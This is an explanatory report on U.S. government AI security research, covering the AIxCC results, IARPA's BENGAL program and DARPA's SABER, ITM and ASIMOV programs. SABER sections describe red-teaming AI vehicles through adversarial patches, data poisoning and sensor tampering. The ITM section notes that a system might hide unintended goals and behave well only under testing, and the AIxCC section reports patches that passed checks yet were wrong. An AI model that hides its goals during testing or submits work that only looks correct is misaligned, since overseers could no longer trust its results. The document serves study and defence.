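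Trail of Bits, a New York security company, divided the job into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools did not work well enough. It avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if each step was simple. For each repair, one agent found the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch and a fourth analyzed any failure.

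Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, gave language models the most freedom. Its system kept a list of suspected flaws, used a model's confidence to filter them and sent agents to investigate. It could also wait at least 45 minutes and then submit a patch for a flaw it hadn't proved.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
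| Correct proofs | 100% | 90.3% | 61.8% |
| Correct patches | 83.8% | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Points lost for inaccuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Spending per point | About $263 | About $180 | About $151 |

Theori would have come second without the penalty for inaccuracy. Most of its wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, so they aren't evidence that its whole approach was unreliable. Theori also spent less per point than Trail of Bits, which advertised its own low cost of $181 per point (Trail of Bits, 2025).

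### Which percentages are right?

DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The program manager, Andrew Carney, reported in his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, that competitors had found 77% of 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. Axios reported the same figures. The competition administrator later determined that only 63 flaws had been planted, and DARPA corrected its announcement to 86% found and 68% patched. Zhang and colleagues also count 63.

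The corrected announcement still mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The 68% is 43 out of all 63 planted flaws, whereas 43 is 80% of the 54 that teams found.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
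| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Results improved more for finding flaws than for patching them between the two rounds, but this comparison can't show how much the systems themselves had improved. The rounds used different code and rules, and the teams had another year of work and newer language models. The organizers also made some of the final's flaws easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test repairs.

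DARPA also put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That average covers proofs, patches, verdicts and bundles, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, a figure that is higher partly because several teams often worked on the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of work on the systems.

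The $152 figure is hard to reproduce, even as an average over all successes. That average would require about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, since one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta had a large lead mainly because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues divide the final into seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on, but their scores stopped rising after the third and fourth phases, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory, and its system never recovered.

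Kim, whose team won, said in DARPA's podcast that the team found a serious fault in its system six hours before the deadline. During the final, the system also failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project, Apache POI.

The scoreboard is a poor guide to which methods work best. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1 points, but a bug in its submission software left it with only 14.2 points for patches, and it finished sixth. In another case, a planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs.

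Bundle points also widened the gaps. They made up more than a third of Team Atlanta's total, but they largely rewarded teams a second time for good patches. Linking a patch to the proof behind it was easy because the system had usually used that proof to write the patch, and seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch was bad.

The contest gives little evidence about how well the systems could judge other tools' warnings. It included only 13 warnings, eight of them correct. Among the teams that assessed all 13, the best got ten right, while calling every warning correct would have got eight right.

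Some flaws were too hard for every system. Two required the system to encrypt or scramble data in exactly the right way, and the language models kept making up wrong results. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one flaw kept making the program time out, which prevented the fuzzers from reaching other flaws behind it.

### After the contest

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Many of them make a program crash or run out of memory, which can be serious but doesn't necessarily let an attacker take control. Kudu Dynamics, the organizing company, and two partners report the flaws privately to the software's maintainers. They keep the details secret until there is a fix or, normally, until 90 days have passed.

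Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that even after the code was released, most of the systems were still largely unusable by anyone but their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer exists. Trail of Bits' system was an exception, because the team had released a version that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running and combining such systems.

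In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that had advised the contest, accepted OSS-CRS as a project (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has set up a group to develop the tools further. DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside extra prizes for putting the technology to use, and each finalist could earn up to $200,000 of this money in $10,000 increments.

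According to short summaries on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, and OSS-CRS has found 25 in 16. The tools therefore appear to work outside the contest, but the summaries don't include how serious the flaws were or how many the maintainers fixed.

The 2025 results clearly no longer show the best that AI can do, because newer general-purpose models are more capable. The finalists used models such as GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in ability in early 2026 and cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example, but they don't give any newer model's score on the AIxCC flaws, so there is no direct comparison. They expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible. Fuzzers and other conventional tools should remain useful, because models still report flaws that don't exist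 and give different answers from one run to the next.

### Is a patch that passes its tests assured?

A patch is much harder to check than the proof of a flaw. Anyone can run the proof and watch the program crash. But a correct patch has to work for every input, and testers can try only some of them.

Suppose a program copies data from a file into a 64-byte space, using the length stated in the file without checking it. A fuzzer exposes the flaw with a file that states a length of 1,000. One patch rejects only files with a stated length of 1,000, so the program still fails at 999. Another rejects everything above 60, which is safe but also blocks valid files of 61 to 64 bytes. The correct patch rejects everything above 64. If the project's own tests use only files of 10 and 50 bytes, all three patches will pass.

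Mistakes like these were common when Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler patching agents on the planted flaws. One agent produced 57 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 26 of them (46%) were wrong. The other produced 53 that passed, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. Some patches put a fixed limit on an endless loop without correcting its cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another prevented a crash by deleting the line that released some memory, so the program would gradually use more and more memory.

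The finalists' full systems usually did better. Still, about one in six patches from Team Atlanta and about one in five from Trail of Bits were wrong. All 11 patches from Shellphish, another finalist, were correct. Shellphish fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, which may have helped, but it may also have attempted easier repairs.

Passing the tests is therefore evidence that a patch handles the tested inputs correctly, but only weak evidence that it handles others. For some flaws, a formal proof could cover every possible input. In the invented example, an engineer could specify that the program must never write past the 64th byte, and perhaps prove it for every file. Attempting this proof would expose the flaw in the first patch. The second patch is safe but blocks valid files, so exposing its flaw would also require specifying which files the program should accept.

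AIxCC didn't require such proofs, so maintainers still have to review these patches. OSS-CRS can help by combining patches from several systems. This should catch some errors, but systems that use the same language models may make the same mistakes.

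## How do the agencies test language models and fielded AI for security?

IARPA is funding five teams to study language-model weaknesses that matter in intelligence work, and DARPA is assembling a team to attack AI-controlled military vehicles in field exercises. Both efforts began in 2026. Neither agency lists any results on its program pages, so outsiders can judge little more than the design of the tests.

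### What BENGAL studies

IARPA calls its Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) program a "super seedling", an exploratory effort that could lead to a larger program. The call for proposals ran from November 2023 to February 2024, but the work began only in 2026 and is due to last 18 months. IARPA's *BENGAL* lists three topics.

The first is hallucination, when a model makes up a statement. Suppose a bakery's records show that it has doubled its flour order and hired six people. If a model concludes that the bakery expects more customers, that is a reasonable inference. If it adds that the bakery has opened a second shop, that is a hallucination. Neither statement is in the records, so a filter that allows only statements found in the source would block both. IARPA wants detectors that flag the hallucination but keep the inference.

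The second topic is sensitive information, which can leak through a series of individually harmless answers. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about an anonymous survey of a 200-person office. One answer reveals that the author of a comment works in accounts, which has 20 people. Another reveals that the author joined this year, which narrows the group to four, and a third reveals that the author cycles to work, which leaves one person. A detector has to look at the whole series because no single answer identifies anyone.

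IARPA is also interested in making a trained model "unlearn" a fact. Its draft call, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), ruled out filtering the model's output as a way to do this. Unlearning is hard to check because the model may still produce other facts that reveal the one removed. For example, a model that no longer gives the date of a couple's wedding may still say when they celebrated their tenth anniversary.

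The third topic is poisoned sources. In TrojAI, poisoned data meant doctored training examples, but here IARPA also uses the word for biased or dishonest material that a model reads while answering a question. Suppose three online reviews say that a café closes on Mondays, and each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time. If they wrote independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 20%. Software that only counts how many sources agree would treat both cases the same.

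The draft call also had a fourth topic, bias. For example, a summary of a dispute over a new cycle lane might report only the drivers' complaints. IARPA wanted ways to detect such bias and to use language models to show analysts how other groups might see the same event. Bias remains in the program's name but is no longer a listed topic, and IARPA hasn't explained the change on the program page. IARPA's December 2023 fact sheet, *BENGAL* (2023), still included bias in the program's aims, and MeriTalk quotes IARPA's director, Rick Muller, describing it as part of the program after the agency had chosen the teams.

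### How IARPA checks BENGAL's teams

The five lead performers are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory does the testing.

Under the draft call, each team proposes its own tests, measures and targets, and the tester verifies the results and checks that the software works. IARPA planned three evaluations a year. It wanted measures that are easy to interpret and repeat, come with confidence bounds and allow comparisons over time. Teams also had to explain why their targets would be hard to reach with existing methods. The draft proposed a 12-month first phase and an optional second phase of the same length, so the schedule has changed at least in part.

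BENGAL teams design their own tests, whereas TrojAI ran all the detectors on the same hidden models and reported the results on one leaderboard. If one BENGAL team catches 90% of hallucinations in news summaries and another catches 70% in summaries of scientific papers, those figures don't show which method is better. A team could also design an easy test for itself, although having to justify its targets should limit this. The arrangement is still sensible for an exploratory program, because no single test could cover made-up facts, leaked secrets and dishonest sources.

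The teams can't use classified data, so IARPA asked them to propose realistic substitutes, such as a collection of documents that only some users may read. Good scores on these substitutes are weaker evidence than results on an intelligence agency's own files would be.

In the draft, IARPA compared the software it wanted to a virus scanner. It didn't mention TrojAI, but its aim was similar, and it drew a similar distinction between weaknesses that a model's designers put there and those that arise by accident in training. The comparison is imperfect because a virus scanner can look for known malicious code, but a detector can't recognize a hallucination from its wording alone. For example, "the shop opened in May" may be true of one shop and false of another.

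IARPA requires methods that work across different language models and their later versions. This requirement matters more than it did in 2023, because the models available when work began were much newer than those IARPA had in mind when it wrote the draft. The program page doesn't show which topic each team is studying, what targets the teams set or how many hallucinations, leaks or bad sources any method has detected.

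### Why a laboratory attack may fail in the field

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program aims to build an AI *red team*, a group with permission to act as the enemy and look for weaknesses. SABER focuses on machines that move. It covers AI that interprets data, such as a model that recognizes obstacles, and excludes language models. Its program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models but wasn't looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

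According to DARPA's *SABER* call for proposals, researchers first showed in 2014 that an attacker can manipulate AI through its input. In most experiments since then, the attacker has had exact control over the input and full access to the model's weights. DARPA treats the results of these experiments as an upper limit on how well the attacks would work in practice.

An image file is the same every time a model reads it, but a moving vehicle's camera captures an object from changing distances and angles, in changing light and weather. The camera's processing alters the picture further. A sign that is 40 pixels wide at 10 meters is about 10 pixels wide at 40 meters, so the model gets a sixteenth as many pixels. An attack that depends on fine detail loses most of that detail at the longer distance.

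The vehicle may have other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A misleading picture on a box may fool a camera but doesn't change the shape that the lidar measures. When one bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several.

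The red team starts the exercises without passwords or model weights, so it must gain the access an attack needs. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time in the laboratory, but in the field the team has a 50% chance of getting that access and a 50% chance of delivering the attack intact. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%.

Laboratory tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Bastian argued that researchers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the data used for retraining. A model that withstands every altered picture may still fail because someone has tampered with its retraining data. DARPA's upper limit therefore applies to a particular attack, not to the overall risk to the vehicle.

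### What SABER measures

SABER measures how an attack affects the mission, whereas a digital benchmark counts wrong answers, many of which don't matter in use. For example, a vehicle that mistakes a bush for a rock will probably still drive around it. In SABER's first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to reduce the share of missions that a drone completes.

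DARPA combines this effect with the time and cost of the attack in one score, AI red team effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, on scales from 0 to 1. The θ's are weights that add up to 1, and DARPA may choose different ones for the two exercises. A lower P, T or C raises the score.

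Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of one week each. The first establishes a baseline with existing tools. DARPA wants ARTE to be 10% above the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

The table uses invented figures to show two ways to reach the last target. The vehicle normally averages 10 meters per second, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

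| Experiment | Speed under attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8 m/s | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| More damaging attack | 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Quicker, cheaper attack | 8 m/s | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

Both attacks improve the score by 40%, but the quicker one slows the vehicle no more than the baseline attack did. Counting time and cost makes sense because an enemy would value a quick and cheap attack, but a commander who wants to know how badly the vehicle might perform needs to see P by itself. In its slides for bidders, DARPA also calls 1/ARTE a stand-in for operational security risk. It falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in the example as the attacks get better, so a lower value must mean higher risk.

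Average speed is an incomplete measure too. An attack that makes a vehicle overlook an obstacle might not slow it down until it crashes, and one that sends it to the wrong place might not slow it down at all. DARPA says an attack could affect safety and navigation, but speed is the main measure.

The exercises are meant to test whether a red team with the newest tools and methods can assess these systems better than a team without them. A rising score would be only weak evidence that it can, because the team spends nine months attacking the same type of vehicle and would probably improve with practice even with the same tools.

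DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows about its target, from full access to almost none, and to study how much it matters whether an attack is easy to notice. A person supervises the vehicles, and an attack's effect on that person's decisions counts as well. DARPA expects methods that work on both the ground vehicle and the drone to carry over to new systems, because the two differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, although two systems are a small sample.

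Contractors develop the attack tools and combine them in one toolkit, and other teams supply the vehicles. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses their effect. The contractors therefore don't evaluate their own tools, but the government team assesses attacks that it carried out itself. In GARD, DARPA kept the evaluation separate from the teams building defenses.

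Making the vehicles harder to attack is outside SABER's scope, although the red team will tell their developers what it finds.

### Earlier work, contractors and secrecy

SABER starts from the kind of attack that GARD's researchers studied, including printed adversarial patches. In the slides, DARPA mentions the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library behind GARD's Armory testbed, but argues that no adequate tools exist for testing AI under operational conditions. DARPA models SABER's testing process on the Pentagon's six-stage cybersecurity tests, which end with a full adversarial assessment. DARPA said AI security testing had reached only the third stage, finding isolated weaknesses.

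The ground vehicle may also come from an earlier program. The bidder who asked about sensors assumed it would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and DARPA didn't correct the assumption. Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER's vehicles crossed difficult terrain without human help in their final tests in late 2025. RACER's software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, so a weakness in it could affect more than one design.

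At least three companies have SABER contracts. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million on February 1, 2026. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), which also leads the testing in AIQ, announced a $4 million contract in May. It is working with Scientific Systems Company on physical attacks. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, a record of Lockheed Martin's contract, lists 51 bids.

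DARPA had planned to start the program in November 2025. If its 24-month schedule runs from February 2026 instead, as Lockheed Martin's contract does, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026, and the first two experiments were due by the end of August. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests the actual dates could be later. Neither DARPA's program page nor Kitware's announcement includes a baseline, an ARTE score or a measured loss of speed.

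Such figures may never become public. GARD, TrojAI and AIxCC all released software or data, but SABER's contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed result could show an enemy how to stop a vehicle that soldiers rely on. But they may also prevent outside researchers from checking whether laboratory attacks really are much less effective in the field. DARPA intends to pass the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, U.S. Cyber Command and the Army office that provides simulated threats for tests and training.

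## How do DARPA programs measure whether a machine's decisions match human values?

DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program measures how closely a machine's choices resemble those of a particular person. In one test, military medics usually preferred to delegate to a system that decided roughly as they would. A second program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), aims to score how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon behaves in it. DARPA has published no such scores for any weapon.

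ITM deals with decisions on which trained experts disagree, so testers have no single right answer to compare with a machine's. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. ITM began with battlefield triage (deciding which patients to treat first). According to DARPA, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the decision-making systems, and a separate company, CACI, evaluates them.

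### Describing a person and steering a model

ITM's researchers describe people by *decision attributes*, tendencies that affect what someone does when there is no agreed answer. McVay, de Visser and colleagues use four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much a medic favors patients who weren't to blame for what happened, and affiliation focus is how much the medic favors members of their own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and willingness to leave current patients to search for more.

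To measure an attribute, researchers give a medic a series of short scenarios that each force a choice. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) recorded the answers as a distribution, which shows both a person's overall tendency and how much their choices vary. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they had to use fewer.

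A Kitware team describes one way to use a profile. In the method that Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, propose, the profile is a list of target values between 0 and 1. A language model scores every available choice on each attribute, and a simple formula then selects the choice closest to the profile:

distance = √((difference on attribute 1)² + (difference on attribute 2)² + …)

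The profiles and scores in this example are invented. A speeding driver from the medic's own unit has hit a stranger, and their injuries are equally serious. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.2, while Medic B's are 0.3 and 0.9.

| Treat first | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
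| The stranger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

A system steered toward A treats the stranger first, and one steered toward B treats the driver first. The language model only scores the choices and a formula picks one, so a user can inspect the scores to see why it was picked.

But the formula can make the system follow a mild preference every time. If only merit focus mattered, a medic's value of 0.6 would be closer to the stranger's 0.9 than to the driver's 0.1. The system would then always choose the stranger, even if the medic did so in only 60% of such cases.

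### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues score the match with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

When there are a few types of choice, pᵢ is how often the person makes choice i, qᵢ is how often the machine makes it, and mᵢ is the average of the two. A JSD of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. For the medic who favors the stranger 60% of the time, a machine that always favors the stranger has a JSD of 0.24, while one that decides by coin toss has a JSD of 0.01.

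Two decision-makers can favor an option at similar rates but for different reasons and in different cases. For example, two medics who each favor the blameless patient in 60% of cases could still disagree in up to 80% of cases.

### Can language models follow a profile?

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models' choices matched a target value in 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Each choice had a label, such as "high fairness" or "low fairness", for one of six attributes. The researchers described the target in the prompt and counted an answer as correct if its label matched that target.

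They also tried a voting method. The model answered five times with a prompt for the target and five times with a prompt for its opposite, and each answer in the second set counted as a vote against the choice it picked. For instance, if choice A got three votes for and one against, and choice B got two for and four against, A would win by 2 to −2.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for high targets, then for low ones.

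| Model | No target in prompt | Target in prompt | With voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Falcon, 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |

The baseline is about 50% because a model that doesn't know the target makes the same choice whether the target is high or low, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. The improvement for Llama 2 and Mistral is large, but some attributes had very few scenarios (protocol focus had three), and the scenario writers meant the labels to be obvious. The experiment therefore shows that some models can follow a described value, which is easier than predicting what a real medic would do.

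*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used the same scenarios with newer models and no voting. Four general-purpose models scored between 65.7% and 75.3%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than a Mistral model a tenth of its size. Kaleido-XXL, built to judge how values relate to an action, scored 82.6%. All of these models are now much less capable than the best available.

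### Do medics delegate to a system that decides as they would?

In ITM's human tests, medics see a decision-maker's choices without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. The medics then rate how much they trust the decision-maker and say whether they would delegate to it.

In the first such experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a closer match did not significantly predict trust among the 32 participants, who included military medics, nurses and emergency physicians. The researchers blamed unclear scenarios and too few questions. They added injury severity scores to the scenarios and tried again with two attributes: how much priority a medic gives to saving the most lives, and how much to patients' later quality of life. This time, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for the first attribute but not the second.

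They then developed a new way to calculate the profiles, using answers from a larger group of people as a reference. With these profiles, the match predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. This result is promising but needs confirmation with new participants, because they adopted the new method after the old one had given a disappointing result on the same data.

McVay and colleagues report stronger evidence from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When participants had to choose between a system aligned with their own profile and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Alignment was much more weakly linked to their trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.22, and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

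Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used ITM's methods in trials in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trials but gives no results.

### Does a match make the choice right?

In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no target value to match, the model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers steered it toward rewarding good conduct, it chose the other person. A medic who shares that value may trust the second decision more, even though the thief is in greater danger.

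Greater trust can also do harm. *Not someone, but something* (2025) cites a clinical study in which healthcare professionals often followed incorrect AI recommendations, even in high-risk cases. Cohn and colleagues warn that a personalized system could amplify its user's biases, for example by giving low priority to severely disabled patients because the user cares strongly about quality of life. They propose allowing personalization only within the limits of medical doctrine and ethics.

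DARPA (2025) replies that ITM is about difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not about whether an AI is competent. This defense is fair if someone has already ruled out the choices that no competent medic would make. But experts can also disagree because some are prejudiced or mistaken, and a profile would copy those prejudices and mistakes too.

It helps to separate facts from values. In work outside ITM, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, for a decision under a stated view of how bad each kind of error is. If missing an emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best rule is to refer the patient whenever

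probability > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 9 the threshold is 10%, and for k = 3 it is 25%. Two doctors could therefore reasonably disagree about a patient with a 15% chance of needing emergency care. But the accuracy of the 15% estimate is a factual question, which researchers can check against what happens to similar patients.

### Do answers predict behavior?

A medic who favors blameless patients on a computer questionnaire might act differently among real casualties and gunfire, so ITM's researchers also tested participants in virtual reality. McVay and colleagues report that the questionnaire profiles predicted how participants behaved in the simulation, including the order in which they treated patients, but don't report how strong these effects were. The simulation is more realistic than a questionnaire, but participants still know the patients aren't real.

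Trust ratings raise a similar problem. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a study outside the program, covers 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI and then chose whether to delegate to it. In 79% of the trials with high trust ratings, they still checked its work or rejected its help.

This limits what McVay and colleagues' 85% shows, because choosing between two systems is different from choosing whether to give up control at all. The blind design keeps prejudice against machines from affecting the result, but a medic who would delegate to an anonymous decision-maker might refuse on learning that it is software. Whether people would give up control matters more in the second phase, which began in April 2025. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes that phase as aiming at delegation without human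 supervision of each decision. The phase also extends the work to cybersecurity.

### Scoring the ethics of an autonomous weapon

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for a benchmark and chooses autonomous weapons as the most demanding case. The program doesn't build weapons or their software. Teams have to turn the Defense Department's five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things they can measure in simulation. The benchmark should also cover the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent (what the commander wants the operation to achieve).

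DARPA judges the benchmarks on three criteria. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios and systems that a benchmark can assess. *Repeatability* concerns how much small changes in a scenario affect the score. In the second phase, teams must also make their benchmarks *compact*, using as few measures as possible while keeping 90% of the earlier coverage.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors in December 2024. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

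*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Kitware, one of the seven, developed with several partners. The benchmark closely follows ASIMOV's plan. A user conveys the commander's intent by writing a mission objective and describing a scenario, and software then generates thousands of variations. In the demonstration, a simulated drone searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar, and the researchers break the five principles down into 135 observable results, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

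Each result has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the results the drone achieved, and its "confidence" is the share of results it achieved. Diller and colleagues give an example with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

| Run | Achieved | Score | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 50 and 80 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

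The drone's score rises in the second run because it failed the easiest task. Anyone who looked only at the score would think the drone had done better, so the two numbers are useful only together.

It is also debatable whether REBAR's difficulty is ethical. The difficulty of detecting a vehicle depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Poor visibility matters ethically if it could lead a weapon to attack the wrong vehicle. But DARPA said ASIMOV's objective was to measure how weapons reason about complex ethical situations, rather than how well they recognize objects. REBAR also varies the number of bystanders, which is closer to that aim. Users can adjust the difficulty tables, so two users could give the same drone different scores.

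Combining measures of several values also requires deciding how much weight each should get. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, assume that good measures of each value already exist. They propose to calculate the weights from how much each measure varies in simulation, on the grounds that a measure that hardly varies doesn't help a commander choose. By this reasoning, casualties would get little weight if they were high in every scenario.

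Their first formula also seems to contradict their reasoning. They argue that a measure deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action, but the formula gives such a measure the most weight. With two courses of action, an even split of the variance counts for 1 and a 90–10 split counts for only 0.47.

Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a human commander, who also approves the measures beforehand. DARPA has an advisory group on ethics, law and society to review ASIMOV's benchmarks. These safeguards are reasonable, but they mean the benchmark's numbers still depend on people's moral judgments.

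### Alignment without hidden goals

In DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program, "alignment" means that a system's choices resemble a person's. DARPA now describes the program as studying the alignment of "super intelligence", though its published experiments used ordinary language models. AI safety researchers often use the word to discuss a different concern, that a system may secretly pursue an unintended goal and behave well only during testing. Such a system could match a medic's choices on every test question and get a perfect alignment score.

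The models in Hu and colleagues' experiment also explained their choices, but the researchers caution that such explanations have known problems. ITM mainly studies which human values a system should follow. Even a complete answer wouldn't show whether the system had adopted those values or was only imitating them.

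## Who sets the direction of this research and what does it cost?

DARPA's program managers propose most of the topics, the agency's director decides which ones to fund, and Congress provides the money. The White House can also ask for a program directly, as it did in July 2025 for research on understanding and controlling AI. Published funding figures are incomplete, but most known team awards are between about $2 million and $5 million.

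### From an idea to a budget

DARPA program managers can start small with ideas that sound far-fetched. The agency funds "seedlings" to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt", and "explorations" to shorten the time between a concept and an award. A full program needs the director's approval. Stephen Winchell, director since May 2025, previously led the AI and autonomy portfolio at another Pentagon research office.

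The money comes from the annual defense budget. When the President sends Congress a budget request, the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) gives the oversight committees a list of its research budget lines, according to its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The committees then question officials at hearings. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) is the transcript of one held on May 19, 2026. Congress can approve more or less than the administration requested.

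DARPA requested $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027, about 17% more than the $4.322 billion Congress enacted for 2026. Programs on AI security and assurance get only a small share of the agency's budget. ANSR's highest yearly figure, $19 million, would be less than half a percent of the 2026 total.

One program is hard to follow through the budget from year to year, partly because DARPA regrouped its budget lines in fiscal 2026. HigherGov describes a new basic research line whose largest part covers AI, quantum technologies, data science and software security. Readers can't tell from the total for such a line how much DARPA spends on protecting AI.

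### What the programs cost

The table collects the program-level figures and awards that are public. A dash means that no public figure seems to be available.

| Program | Yearly figures for the whole program | Awards or prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GARD | $10 million requested for 2024, nothing for 2025 | – |
| TrojAI | – | – |
| ANSR | $9.6 million (2023), $14 million (2024), $19 million (2025), $4 million (2026) | SRI: $5.4 million |
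| AIxCC | – | $29.5 million in prizes |
| AIQ | – | Kitware: $3.7 million; SRI: $1.8 million |
| SABER | – | Lockheed Martin: $4.7 million; Kitware: $4 million; BAE Systems: $3.9 million |
| CLARA | – | At most $2 million per team |

Team awards are easier to compare than whole programs. SRI lists an award of $5.4 million for ANSR, where it both builds hybrid systems and works on assurance. A team doing only one of these probably received less.

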